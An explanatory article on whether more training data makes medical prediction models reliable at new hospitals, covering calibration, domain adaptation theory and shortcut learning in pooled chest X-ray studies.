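# Does more data from one population make a model reliable in another? Evidence from medicine and from AI safety training

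## What more data can and cannot fix when the population changes

Hospitals use statistical models, trained on past cases with known outcomes, to estimate from a patient's records or scans how likely the patient is to have or develop a condition. Suppose a large city hospital trains a model on 10,000 of its own admissions to estimate the chance that a patient will need intensive care within two days. The model works well there but noticeably worse at a rural hospital two hours away. The city hospital has another 990,000 older admissions in its archive. Would adding them to the training data fix the model for the rural patients, or would that require data from patients elsewhere? Developers of language models face a similar question when the examples that teach a model good conduct come mostly from one language, group of people or kind of situation.

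The *source* is the population that supplies the training data, here the city hospital's patients. The *target* is the population where people use or test the model, here the rural patients. *Internal validation* means testing on held-out cases from the source. For example, the city hospital sets aside 2,000 admissions, trains the model on the rest, and checks its estimates on the 2,000. *External validation* means testing on cases from a site or population absent from the training data. A good internal result shows that the model did more than memorise cases, but the patterns it learned may not hold elsewhere. A bad external result is also ambiguous because, as Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, a single external score mixes the model's predictive ability with the effect of a different set of patients.

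### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Most medical studies report AUROC (or AUC), the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks cases. *Calibration* is how closely the predicted risks match the rates at which the outcomes occur. For example, about half of the patients with a 50% predicted risk of needing intensive care should end up needing it.

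A model can become miscalibrated while its AUROC stays the same. For example, a hypothetical model might sort patients into a high-risk and a low-risk group and give everyone in the high-risk group a risk of 50%, which is correct in the city.

| | City hospital | Rural hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Needed intensive care | 200 | 50 |
| …of these, in the high group | 160 | 40 |
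| Did not need it, but in the high group | 160 | 190 |
| True risk in the high group | 50% | 17% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At both hospitals, the high group includes 80% of the patients who need intensive care and 20% of those who don't, so the model ranks patients equally well at both. (If we pair a patient who needs intensive care with one who doesn't, the one who needs it scores higher in 64% of pairs, and the two tie in 32%, with each tie counting as half.) But a rural patient with a predicted risk of 50% has a real risk of 17%.

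*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, compared several model designs across public X-ray collections. When the models were tested outside the collection they were trained on, AUROC fell much less than F1 and AUPRC, two scores that weigh false alarms against true ones. Those two scores fall automatically where a disease is rarer, so their drop alone would prove little. But the models also flagged many more of the healthy patients while still catching most of the sick ones, which a change in how common the disease is would not cause by itself. The size of the loss depended more on which two collections the researchers paired than on which model they used.

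### Three ways in which populations differ

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the source and target populations in the inputs, in how common the outcomes are, or in how inputs and outcomes are related. These three kinds of shift need quite different remedies.

The patients at the two hospitals may differ only in the inputs to the model. The rural patients may be older or have more farm injuries, but patients with the same measurements run the same risk at either hospital. More data from the city hospital can help in this case, provided it includes at least some patients like the rural ones.

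Only the prevalence changed in the table above, and more city data cannot correct for that. Another million city admissions would just estimate the city's 50% more precisely. To adjust that figure, the rural hospital needs only a count of its own outcomes. The odds of needing intensive care are 1 to 4 in the city and 1 to 19 in the countryside. Dividing the rural odds by the city odds, then multiplying by the high group's odds in the city (1 to 1), gives rural odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of 17%.

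The hard case is a changed relation between inputs and outcome. Say the city's doctors order a lactate blood test only when a patient already worries them, while the rural hospital runs it on half of all patients as routine. In the city, the mere presence of a lactate result in the record is a sign of danger. In the countryside it means next to nothing. More city data will teach the model the city's meaning more exactly. (The hospital marks that X-ray models have used as a shortcut to the diagnosis belong here as well.)

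A possible real example is *When Validation Fails* (2025), which tested a model of systolic blood pressure, trained on one intensive care database (MIMIC-III), on 1,060 cases from another (eICU). The measure was R², the share of the variation that a model explains; zero is no better than always predicting the average. To rule out missing or filled-in data as the cause, one version of the model used only features defined identically in both databases. Its R² still fell from 0.214 to −0.115. *When Validation Fails* interprets this as evidence that the learned relationships themselves did not carry over. That is plausible, but R² can also turn negative when average blood pressure differs between the databases, which a simple recalibration would fix.

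Real transfers usually combine all three changes. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026), AUROC dropped from 0.794 in internal validation to 0.717 on BRFSS, a large US health survey. Of the people the model flagged, 43.8% had diabetes in the internal test and only 22.3% in the survey. Diabetes was less common in the survey (13.3% against 18.5%), the predictors had different distributions, and the survey relied on self-reported diagnoses, while the development data had laboratory confirmation. The study does not separate the effects of these differences. Prevalence can't explain the whole decline, since a change in prevalence alone does not alter AUROC.

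### A part of the error that shrinks and a part that stays

Radiologists sometimes distinguish between narrow generalization, to new cases from the same distribution, and broad generalization, to cases from a different one. Gao's *Exploring Model Generalizability*, a digest of articles from a radiology journal, lists a larger training set among the remedies for failures of narrow generalization. For failures of broad generalization, it recommends finding signals that stay stable across sites and deliberately testing for them.

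A model's error on the target population has two parts. The first is sampling error, which arises because a model trained on few examples fits chance patterns in them. This error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The second part comes from the mismatch between the source and target populations, and it does not depend on the number of source examples.

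The standard formal statement comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider yes-or-no predictions by a model *h* from some fixed class of models, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of inputs. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, their bound is:

target error of *h* ≤ source error of *h* + ½ *d* + λ

The source error is the rate of wrong answers on the source population. More source data reduces it towards the lowest rate that any model in the class can achieve.

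The divergence *d* measures how much two models' rate of disagreement can differ between the source and the target. It is twice the largest difference for any pair of models in the class. In the lactate example, one model might flag patients with a high lactate value and another might flag everyone with a lactate result on file. If 12% of city patients get the test and 10% have high values, the models disagree on 2% of city patients. If half of rural patients get the test and 10% have high values, the models disagree on 40% of rural patients. The difference is 0.38, so ½ *d* is at least 0.38. City data give little reason to prefer one model to the other, but the choice affects 40% of patients at the rural hospital.

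The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint model, meaning the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the class can reach. It is small if one such model could serve both hospitals well.

The proof compares *h* with the best joint model, *h*\*. On the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most ½ *d*. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of *h* is therefore at most its source error plus ½ *d* plus λ, where λ is the sum of the errors of *h*\* on the source and the target.

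Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate the divergence without outcome labels, by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. If it does no better than chance, models of that class can't distinguish the populations. If it separates them perfectly, the estimate reaches its maximum of 2. The bound adds half the divergence, so it then permits an error rate of 100%. This procedure estimates a simpler divergence that is never larger than *d*, so it can understate the problem. More unlabelled cases make the estimate more precise but don't reduce the divergence itself.

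The bound is an upper limit on error, so when the divergence is large a model can fail but doesn't have to. In the paper's experiment, the task was to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing as the target and other products as sources. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone put the bound well above one half, the error rate of random guessing, so it gave no useful limit on the error. The bound was more useful for ranking the sources, because the more distant ones did give higher error on clothing.

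λ is less forgiving. By definition no model's two errors can add up to less than λ, so a model's target error is *at least* λ minus its source error. If λ is 0.30 and training has brought the source error down to 0.05, the target error cannot be below 0.25, and fitting the source still better only raises that floor. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) accordingly treats a low joint error as a condition for any transfer at all, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that even a divergence of zero may not be enough without it. This is the situation when two populations disagree about the right answer itself, as groups of people asked to rate a chatbot's replies may do. Nor can anyone measure λ from source data, because it depends on the target's labels.

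### A hundred times more data

For example, the total error could be the sum of a sampling error of 1/√n, where n is the number of source examples, and a fixed mismatch of 0.08.

| Source examples | Sampling error | Mismatch | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.08 | 0.180 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.090 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.081 |

Going from 100 examples to 10,000 halves the error. Going from 10,000 to a million, which is more than the city hospital's whole archive, reduces the remaining error by a tenth. Halving the mismatch at 10,000 examples would have brought the error to 0.05. So a team that has repeatedly seen more data help while its model was small may be wrong to expect the same from the next batch.

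Ben-David and colleagues found a starker version of this when they analysed how to weight a large source against a small set of labelled target cases. With values chosen to resemble their review data (a linear model on 1,600 word features and a total mismatch of 0.715), the best weighting changes abruptly at about 3,130 target cases, beyond which it is better to ignore the source entirely, even if it is infinite. The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from minimising the bound rather than the error itself. The analysis also covers only blending two data sets in one round of training, not learning general features from the source and then training further on the target. In their experiments, too, adding reviews of other products stopped reducing test error once there were enough clothing reviews.

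### When a larger source does help

The table assumes a fixed 0.08, but in practice some of what looks like mismatch can be sampling error in a small subgroup of the source data. Suppose that 0.5% of the city's admissions are elderly people from the countryside who closely resemble the rural hospital's patients. There would be 50 of them among 10,000 admissions and 5,000 among a million, so by the same 1/√n rule, the sampling error within that subgroup would fall from about 0.14 to 0.014. The change would barely show up in internal validation, because even a model that got every one of these patients wrong would lose only half a percentage point of overall accuracy. At the rural hospital, it could account for most of the difference between a bad model and a good one.

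This works only if the original data includes some cases from the target population, because otherwise collecting more of the same data won't add any. Those cases must also be representative of the target population. Rural patients who end up in a city hospital may be sicker than those who stay near home, and the city's doctors will order tests for them according to city practice. The model must also be flexible enough to treat these cases differently from the rest.

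Azizmalayeri and colleagues offer some evidence that this kind of resemblance matters. Using Dutch registry data on deaths after a heart valve procedure, they trained a network to compress and reconstruct the records of the development patients. They then measured how unfamiliar a new patient was by the network's error in reconstructing that patient's record. In several settings, a model looked poor on the external patients as a whole, but for some subgroups it did as well as in internal validation once they accounted for differences in patient characteristics. They also found clinically relevant failures in a subgroup where the model's overall score was acceptable.

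Combining data from several sources can deliberately supply the needed cases. Ben-David and colleagues prove a second bound for this, which uses the divergence between the target and a weighted mixture of sources. A mixture may approximate the target better than any single source in it does. But sampling error shrinks fastest when every example counts equally, so giving more weight to the few most relevant hospitals loses part of the benefit of a larger dataset.

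### How often models do worse elsewhere

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that tested 86 algorithms for diagnosis from medical images on external data. Seventy (81%) performed worse on external data than on internal data. The drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms, and 21 of those had a substantial drop of at least 0.10.

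Chance would produce some of these drops, because the external data sets were much smaller than the development sets and small sets give noisy scores. But noise should raise about as many scores as it lowers. Ridley's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* gives a breakdown in which only four algorithms improved by 0.05 or more, while 42 fell by at least that much. Optimistic internal scores probably account for some of the gap too, because teams tune and select their models on their own data. The improvements are also suspect. In the study with the largest one, the external set was a public collection of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward cases.

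Yu and colleagues also looked for an effect of data size, which bears directly on the city hospital's archive. As quoted in Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, they found that neither the size of the development data nor the number of institutions behind it had a statistically significant effect on external performance. This result does not support the expectation that larger or more varied data will fix the problem, but it is weak evidence either way. The algorithms dealt with different diseases, body parts and scanners. Those differences could easily hide a real effect, and they also prevented Yu and colleagues from pooling the results into one estimate. Publication bias may have distorted the count as well.

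In a newer review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) searched for studies of CT and MRI models from January 2022 to June 2025 and included only six. The median drop in AUROC was about 0.03. They stress losses of specificity (the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears) of up to 24 percentage points, but that figure comes from one model for neck fractures, tested on older trauma patients, and specificity rose in two of the six studies. They also observed smaller gaps for models trained on larger, multi-centre data. However, six studies are too few to separate the effect of more data from the effect of using several centres, and the researchers themselves call these insights qualitative.

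Reviews of single conditions are consistent with Yu's count. In *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, which covers intensive care, AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on external patients, and these losses were common among models from single centres with little diversity. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* reports a median AUROC of 0.81 for 40 internally validated models and 0.75 for ten externally validated ones, though the two groups are not the same models. In esophageal cancer, the gap does not seem to have closed over time. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* found that internal AUROC gradually rose from 2019 to 2026 while external AUROC gradually fell, based on only 27 internal and 16 external validation sets.

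## Pneumonia on chest X-rays: one hospital, then two

The reviews show how often models do worse elsewhere, but not why. An experiment on chest X-rays, which made the problem widely known, helps explain why. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia on X-rays from three US hospital systems.

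| | NIH Clinical Center | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Average age | 47 | 63 | 50 |
| X-rays with a pneumonia label | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |

The large difference in pneumonia rates probably has two causes. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff bring to inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. Also, the software that labeled Mount Sinai's X-rays from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

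Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both, which is called *pooled training*. They used the Indiana data only for external validation. The table shows the AUROC of each network on each set of test patients.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
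| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did worse on the other hospital's X-rays than on their own. Neither did significantly worse at Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

On a test set combining the two hospitals, the pooled network has an AUROC of 0.931, far higher than either single-hospital network. Yet it is hardly better than the Mount Sinai network at Mount Sinai, and slightly worse than the NIH network at NIH. This can happen because AUROC measures how often a network ranks a sick patient above a healthy one. In about 73% of those pairs in the combined set, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from NIH, so a network can rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate,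 without looking at the images, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But the token wasn't necessary, because when an NIH image was divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

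A network could also tell departments apart within a single hospital. Among Mount Sinai's portable X-rays, it distinguished inpatient wards from the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's system stored images with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only afterwards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so the type of machine could help predict the diagnosis. More X-rays from Mount Sinai would have shown the same link. Wang and Zhang also found, in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, that chest X-ray models did worse once the researchers matched or reweighted patients so that information known before the X-ray no longer predicted its label.

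### How pooling creates a shortcut

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. Pooling data from two hospitals can create a shortcut that was not present in either hospital's data alone.

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays. At A, 400 of the patients have pneumonia, and at B, 40 do. At both hospitals, a cloudy patch shows on the X-rays of 70% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. Each hospital's images also carry a distinctive mark, such as the shape of its metal token.

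Every image from hospital A has the same mark, so a model trained only on those images can learn nothing from the mark and has to use the patch. At A, the risk of being sick is 70% for patients with a patch (280 of 400) and 20% for those without one (120 of 600). With the usual cut-off of 50%, the model flags everyone with a patch, at either hospital.

Adding hospital B to the training data makes the mark informative, because 40% of the patients with A's mark are sick, compared with only 4% of those with B's. Using both the mark and the patch fits the pooled data better than using the patch alone, so training tends to produce a model that uses both. Of B's 220 patients with a patch, 28 (13%) are sick. This risk is below the cut-off, so the pooled model flags nobody at hospital B.

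| Group | Patients | Correct after training on A | Correct after training on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, hospital A | 400 | 70% | 70% |
| Healthy, hospital A | 600 | 80% | 80% |
| Sick, hospital B | 40 | 70% | 0% |
| Healthy, hospital B | 960 | 80% | 100% |
| All patients | 2,000 | 78% | 86% |

Overall accuracy rises by eight percentage points, but the model now misses every sick patient at hospital B. *Worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups, therefore falls from 70% to 0%.

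But the pooled model's risk estimates are correct, since 13% of B's patients with a patch are sick. Within each hospital, it still ranks patients with a patch above those without, so its AUROC there stays at 0.75. Lowering the cut-off to 10% for hospital B would restore the original results.

The problem could be worse at a new hospital, C. Suppose C has two scanners, one producing images like A's and the other images like B's. Each takes half the X-rays, and pneumonia is equally common among the patients each one scans. The pooled model gives a patient without a patch on the first scanner a 20% risk of pneumonia, but a patient with a patch on the second a risk of only 13%. No single cut-off can correct this, because the model ranks the two patients in the wrong order. Its AUROC at C is about 0.63, whereas the model trained on A alone would still reach 0.75.

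A real network might also lose accuracy at A and B. If the mark is easier to learn than the patch, relying on it leaves less error for training to correct, so the network may learn less about what pneumonia looks like.

### Varying the pneumonia rates on purpose

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

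| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on both hospitals combined | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The combined score rose with the difference between the hospitals' pneumonia rates, regardless of which hospital had the higher rate, as expected if the networks used an X-ray's hospital of origin to predict pneumonia. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well at Indiana as at the hospitals whose data it was trained on.

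The shortcut may also have made the networks worse at Indiana, but this is less certain. All four unequal training sets gave a lower AUROC there than the balanced one. However, the four scores come from the same 39 pneumonia cases, and even the lowest score's confidence interval (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the balanced network's (0.645 to 0.819). The most unequal sets also took nearly all of their pneumonia cases from one hospital, so they contained less variety in the disease itself.

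The original pooled network makes the picture more complicated still. Its two hospitals differed almost thirtyfold in their pneumonia rates, yet its AUROC of 0.815 at Indiana was the highest of any network in the study. It had several times as much training data as the networks in the second experiment, and this may have outweighed the shortcut. (With so few cases, the advantage over the single-hospital networks could also be chance.)

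### Adding the very hospital used in the test

Zech and colleagues could pool data from only one pair of hospitals. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, the NIH images again, and PadChest from Spain. Each collection contained between 100,000 and 243,000 X-rays after they discarded side views. They trained separate models for nine labels: seven conditions, "any of these conditions" and "no finding".

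For each label, they trained one model on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second one. They trained each model three times from different random starts, tested both models on held-out patients from both collections, and compared worst-group accuracy across the same four groups as in the example above. Four starting collections, three possible additions to each and nine labels make 108 comparisons.

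Pooling the data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), although the pooled model should have had a large advantage. It was trained on patients from both hospitals in the test, while the other model was trained on patients from only one. A hospital that adds outside data in the hope of reaching a third population would be in a weaker position.

The pooled models had also trained on more X-rays. To remove that advantage, Compton and colleagues ran a *matched-size comparison*, cutting each pooled training set to the size of the original collection. Worst-group accuracy then fell in 51% of cases. In the other 49%, replacing part of the original data with data from the second hospital still helped. Some, but not all, of the benefit of adding a second hospital therefore came from having more images.

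To see whether the shortcut caused the losses, they looked at which patients the models got wrong. Using the hospital to predict disease raises accuracy for sick patients at the hospital where the disease is more common and for healthy patients at the other, and lowers it for everyone else. In 37 of the 47 losses, accuracy rose for the first two groups and fell for the rest. If the pooled models had only become more reluctant to flag anyone, accuracy would have risen for healthy patients at both hospitals and fallen for sick patients at both. The pattern therefore suggests that the models used the shortcut.

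Chest X-rays contain enough information for a network to identify their source. A network could tell MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from the other two collections with 99.6% accuracy using only a square of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the image. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* also reports almost perfect identification of the source of images from these four collections. Compton and colleagues found that even models trained only to detect disease encoded enough information to distinguish between hospitals they had never seen. This doesn't prove that those models used the information in their predictions, since identifying the hospital doesn't help a model trained on data from only one.

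The risk of a loss depended on which hospital's images were added. Adding the NIH images lowered worst-group accuracy in 59% of cases, compared with 33% for MIMIC-CXR. For most conditions, the rarer the disease was in the added collection relative to the original, the worse the result. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) also found, in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, that extra sources can reduce both overall accuracy and accuracy in the worst subgroup.

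### Why an enlarged heart gained and pneumonia lost

Differences in disease rates can't fully explain these results. Cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, was about seven times as common in MIMIC-CXR as in the NIH images, and pneumonia was about five times as common. If rates alone explained the losses, adding a second collection should have reduced accuracy for cardiomegaly at least as much as for pneumonia. Instead, it improved worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly almost every time, while pneumonia had few improvements and many large losses.

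Compton and colleagues suggest that this is because cardiomegaly is easier to see. The median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia. Knowing the hospital's disease rate adds little to the prediction when an image shows the disease clearly, but it helps more with pneumonia, which is harder to recognise.

Another possible reason they mention is that the hospitals' labels may not mean the same thing. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) provide good evidence for this in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*. They found that models for cardiomegaly were among the best at transferring between collections, but for pneumonia, the NIH model did poorly elsewhere and the other models did poorly on NIH. Cohen and colleagues also compared NIH's original labels with other teams' labels for some of the same images. For pneumonia, agreement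 on positive cases was as low as 10% on the F1 score, where 100% is perfect.

The labelling software can make basic errors. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a report on a patient with lymphoma whose doctors wanted to rule out pneumonia. The radiologist found nothing to suggest it, but the software matched the word "pneumonia" and recorded the disease as present. If these errors differ between two hospitals, they can raise λ, the error of the best joint model in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

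### Why balancing the disease rates helped only sometimes

If the shortcut comes from unequal disease rates, equalizing the rates should remove it. For each pair of collections, Compton and colleagues discarded healthy patients from the one with the lower rate until the rates matched. In the invented example, hospital B would keep its 40 sick patients but only 60 of its 960 healthy ones. The mark would then no longer predict disease, and the model would go back to using the patch alone.

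Balancing raised worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had lowered it, but the balanced pair beat the original single hospital in only 33 of these. Balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had helped. Across all 108 comparisons, the balanced pair did worse than the single hospital in about 19%, compared with 43% without balancing.

Part of the reason is that balancing discards data, such as the 900 patients dropped from hospital B. Across all tasks, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 27% of cases compared with ordinary pooling. When Compton and colleagues held the size of the training set fixed, so that balancing no longer reduced the number of images, that share fell to 16%.

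The remaining failures may occur because the hospital still affects how an image should be interpreted. When disease rates are equal, knowing the hospital alone doesn't help predict disease, but knowing it together with the image can. For example, a faint haze might come from either fluid in the lung or hospital B's older scanner. The haze suggests disease if the image is clearly from hospital A, but if it is clearly from B, the scanner is a likely explanation and the patient is probably healthy. When the hospital is unclear from the image, the model's estimate depends on the mix of patients from the two hospitals in its training data, and that mix may be different where people use the model.

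Compton and colleagues take this argument from earlier theoretical work, and one of their results fits it. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the hospital was also hardest to identify from the internal representations of the atelectasis models (93% against 99%). This is weak evidence for the theory, however, because it comes from only one condition.

### How much of the harm survives a different cut-off

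In the invented example, worst-group accuracy fell from 70% to 0% while the model's ability to rank patients at A and B didn't change. The example also shows the pattern that Compton and colleagues found in 37 of their 47 losses. So the pattern is evidence that a model uses the hospital to make predictions, but not that it has become worse at detecting the disease.

This effect could be large in their experiments. A model would have to flag 84% of a group of healthy patients for that group to score 0.16, the median for pneumonia. The worst group was far more likely to be sick patients whom the model missed, as happens when the cut-off is too high for a rare disease. The code published by Compton and colleagues also draws equally sized batches from each hospital during training. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the training images from MIMIC-CXR alone, but in about 4% once NIH, where the rate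 is 1.3%, is added. Even a model that couldn't recognise hospitals would then give everyone lower risks and miss more sick patients at the same cut-off. This would explain why adding a hospital with a lower disease rate tended to do more damage. It may also partly explain why balancing helped, since balancing raises the disease rate in the training data.

Moving the cut-off can greatly raise worst-group accuracy. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) used a standard test of whether models rely on shortcuts in photographs of celebrities. An ordinary model had a worst-group accuracy of 34.5%. Multiplying its scores for each class by a constant, chosen on a small validation set, raised this to 82.8% without retraining. This was close to the results of methods designed to train models without shortcuts.

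AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it would show how much of the harm remains once the cut-off is set aside. Compton and colleagues plot the AUROC of their one- and two-hospital models in an appendix, but they don't count how often it fell, so there is no AUROC figure to compare with the 43%. They chose worst-group accuracy because AUROC can hide that a model works at one hospital and fails at another.

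AUROC results from other studies suggest that most of the harm would disappear. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, pooling changed AUROC by +0.003 at Mount Sinai and −0.017 at NIH, both small compared with the uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues trained a model on all of their collections together, including the four that Compton used. Its AUROC was higher than that of almost every model trained on a single collection, except for pneumonia on the NIH images. They point out that the pooled model did well because its training data included the hospital it was tested on, but this was also true of Compton's pooled models. The comparison isn't exact, because Cohen's model combined more collections and had more data. Still, pooling seems rarely to make a model worse at ranking patients at the hospitals that supplied the data, with pneumonia the most likely exception.

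Strong shortcuts can make a model worse at ranking patients from another hospital, as at the invented hospital C. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tested models on data in which the researchers had reversed the relation between the disease and a confounding feature. When 95% of the training patients with that feature had the disease, most methods for removing shortcuts improved AUROC by about 5–10%. The methods helped little at moderate rates, and even Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34% is far below 95%.

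A badly placed cut-off still harms patients if it isn't corrected, and it usually isn't. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) looked at 53 papers that used common medical image collections and found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibrating the model. About three quarters did not report how they turned scores into decisions, so they probably chose whichever class had the highest score. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* argues that hospitals can rarely adjust the cut-offs of a model they receive from elsewhere. If so, worst-group accuracy at a fixed cut-off is a realistic measure of what patients would experience.

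The correction needs only the new disease rate, as in the example of the rural hospital. Godau and colleagues tested a method of this kind on models for 30 medical image tasks. On the two-class tasks, it reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%. But the method assumes that the disease looks the same at both hospitals, so it would not help if the errors came from a changed scanner or a different labelling practice.

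## Equal numbers of chest X-rays from one source or four

Compton and colleagues tested every pooled model at the hospitals that had supplied its training data, and adding a second hospital's data sometimes made the model worse even there. To find out whether variety helps at a new hospital, researchers need to compare models trained on equal amounts of data from one source or several, and test them at a hospital that supplied none of it. *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of this kind, using 612,444 X-rays from five collections in Vietnam, Spain and the United States.

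Four of the collections are the ones Compton and colleagues used: NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. The fifth, VinDr-CXR, comes from two hospitals in Vietnam. Radiologists labelled all of its images by hand, whereas the labels in the other four come wholly or mostly from software that reads radiologists' reports. The models had to recognise six conditions and the absence of any abnormality, and the researchers averaged the AUROC over these seven labels.

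They left out each collection in turn and trained a model on 60,000 images, 15,000 from each of the other four. They compared it with models trained on just one of those four, and tested all of them on the collection they had left out. Each single-collection model was also trained on 60,000 images, except the VinDr-CXR model, because that collection has only 15,000 training images.

The four-source models used *federated training*, in which each hospital keeps its images on site, trains a copy of the model on them, and sends only the weights to a central server. The server averages the weights into a single model and sends it back for another round.

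The table shows the AUROC of a standard convolutional network.

| Trained on | VinDr-CXR | NIH | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (15,000 images) | – | 0.642 | 0.675 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| NIH | 0.846 | – | 0.736 | 0.746 | 0.804 |
| CheXpert | 0.856 | 0.740 | – | 0.769 | 0.812 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.869 | 0.734 | 0.765 | – | 0.824 |
| PadChest | 0.847 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.745 | – |
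| The four others (15,000 each) | 0.870 | 0.739 | 0.745 | 0.766 | 0.828 |

The four-source models beat the Vietnamese model by 0.054 to 0.097, but they had four times as many images. In the other 16 comparisons, which used equal numbers of images, the four-source model scored higher in 13, by up to 0.032, and its average advantage over all 16 was 0.012. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a vision transformer, a newer type of network. The four-source model again scored higher in 13 of the 16 comparisons, with an average advantage of 0.018.

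The clearest exception is the test on CheXpert, where the model trained only on MIMIC-CXR scored 0.765 and the four-source model scored 0.745. The MIMIC-CXR model also scored higher when both used the transformer (0.776 against 0.765). On PadChest, the MIMIC-CXR model scored almost the same as the four-source model (0.824 against 0.828).

A developer who had chosen MIMIC-CXR would have done about as well as one who mixed four sources. On the four collections where both can be compared, the MIMIC-CXR model was ahead by an average of 0.003 when both used the convolutional network, and the two were level when both used the transformer. (The best single source also matches the pool in some predictions for intensive care.) But a developer who had chosen PadChest would have done about 0.02 worse than one who mixed sources, with either network. Mixing therefore mainly protected against picking a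 poor source, which is valuable when nobody knows in advance which source suits the new hospital.

### Two hospitals that share a labelling method

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert transfer well to each other because they share a labelling method. According to *CheXbert* (2020), the labels in both collections came from the same software, the CheXpert labeller, while the NIH labels came from an older program called NegBio.

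The choice of labelling program can change what a label means. If a radiologist writes that pneumonia "cannot be excluded", one program may mark the finding as uncertain, which Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues counted as negative, while another misses the doubt and marks the patient as having pneumonia. *CheXpert* (2019), the paper that introduced the Stanford collection, compared its labeller with the NIH one on 1,000 reports that radiologists had also labelled. The CheXpert labeller was much better at detecting uncertainty, particularly for cardiomegaly, pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

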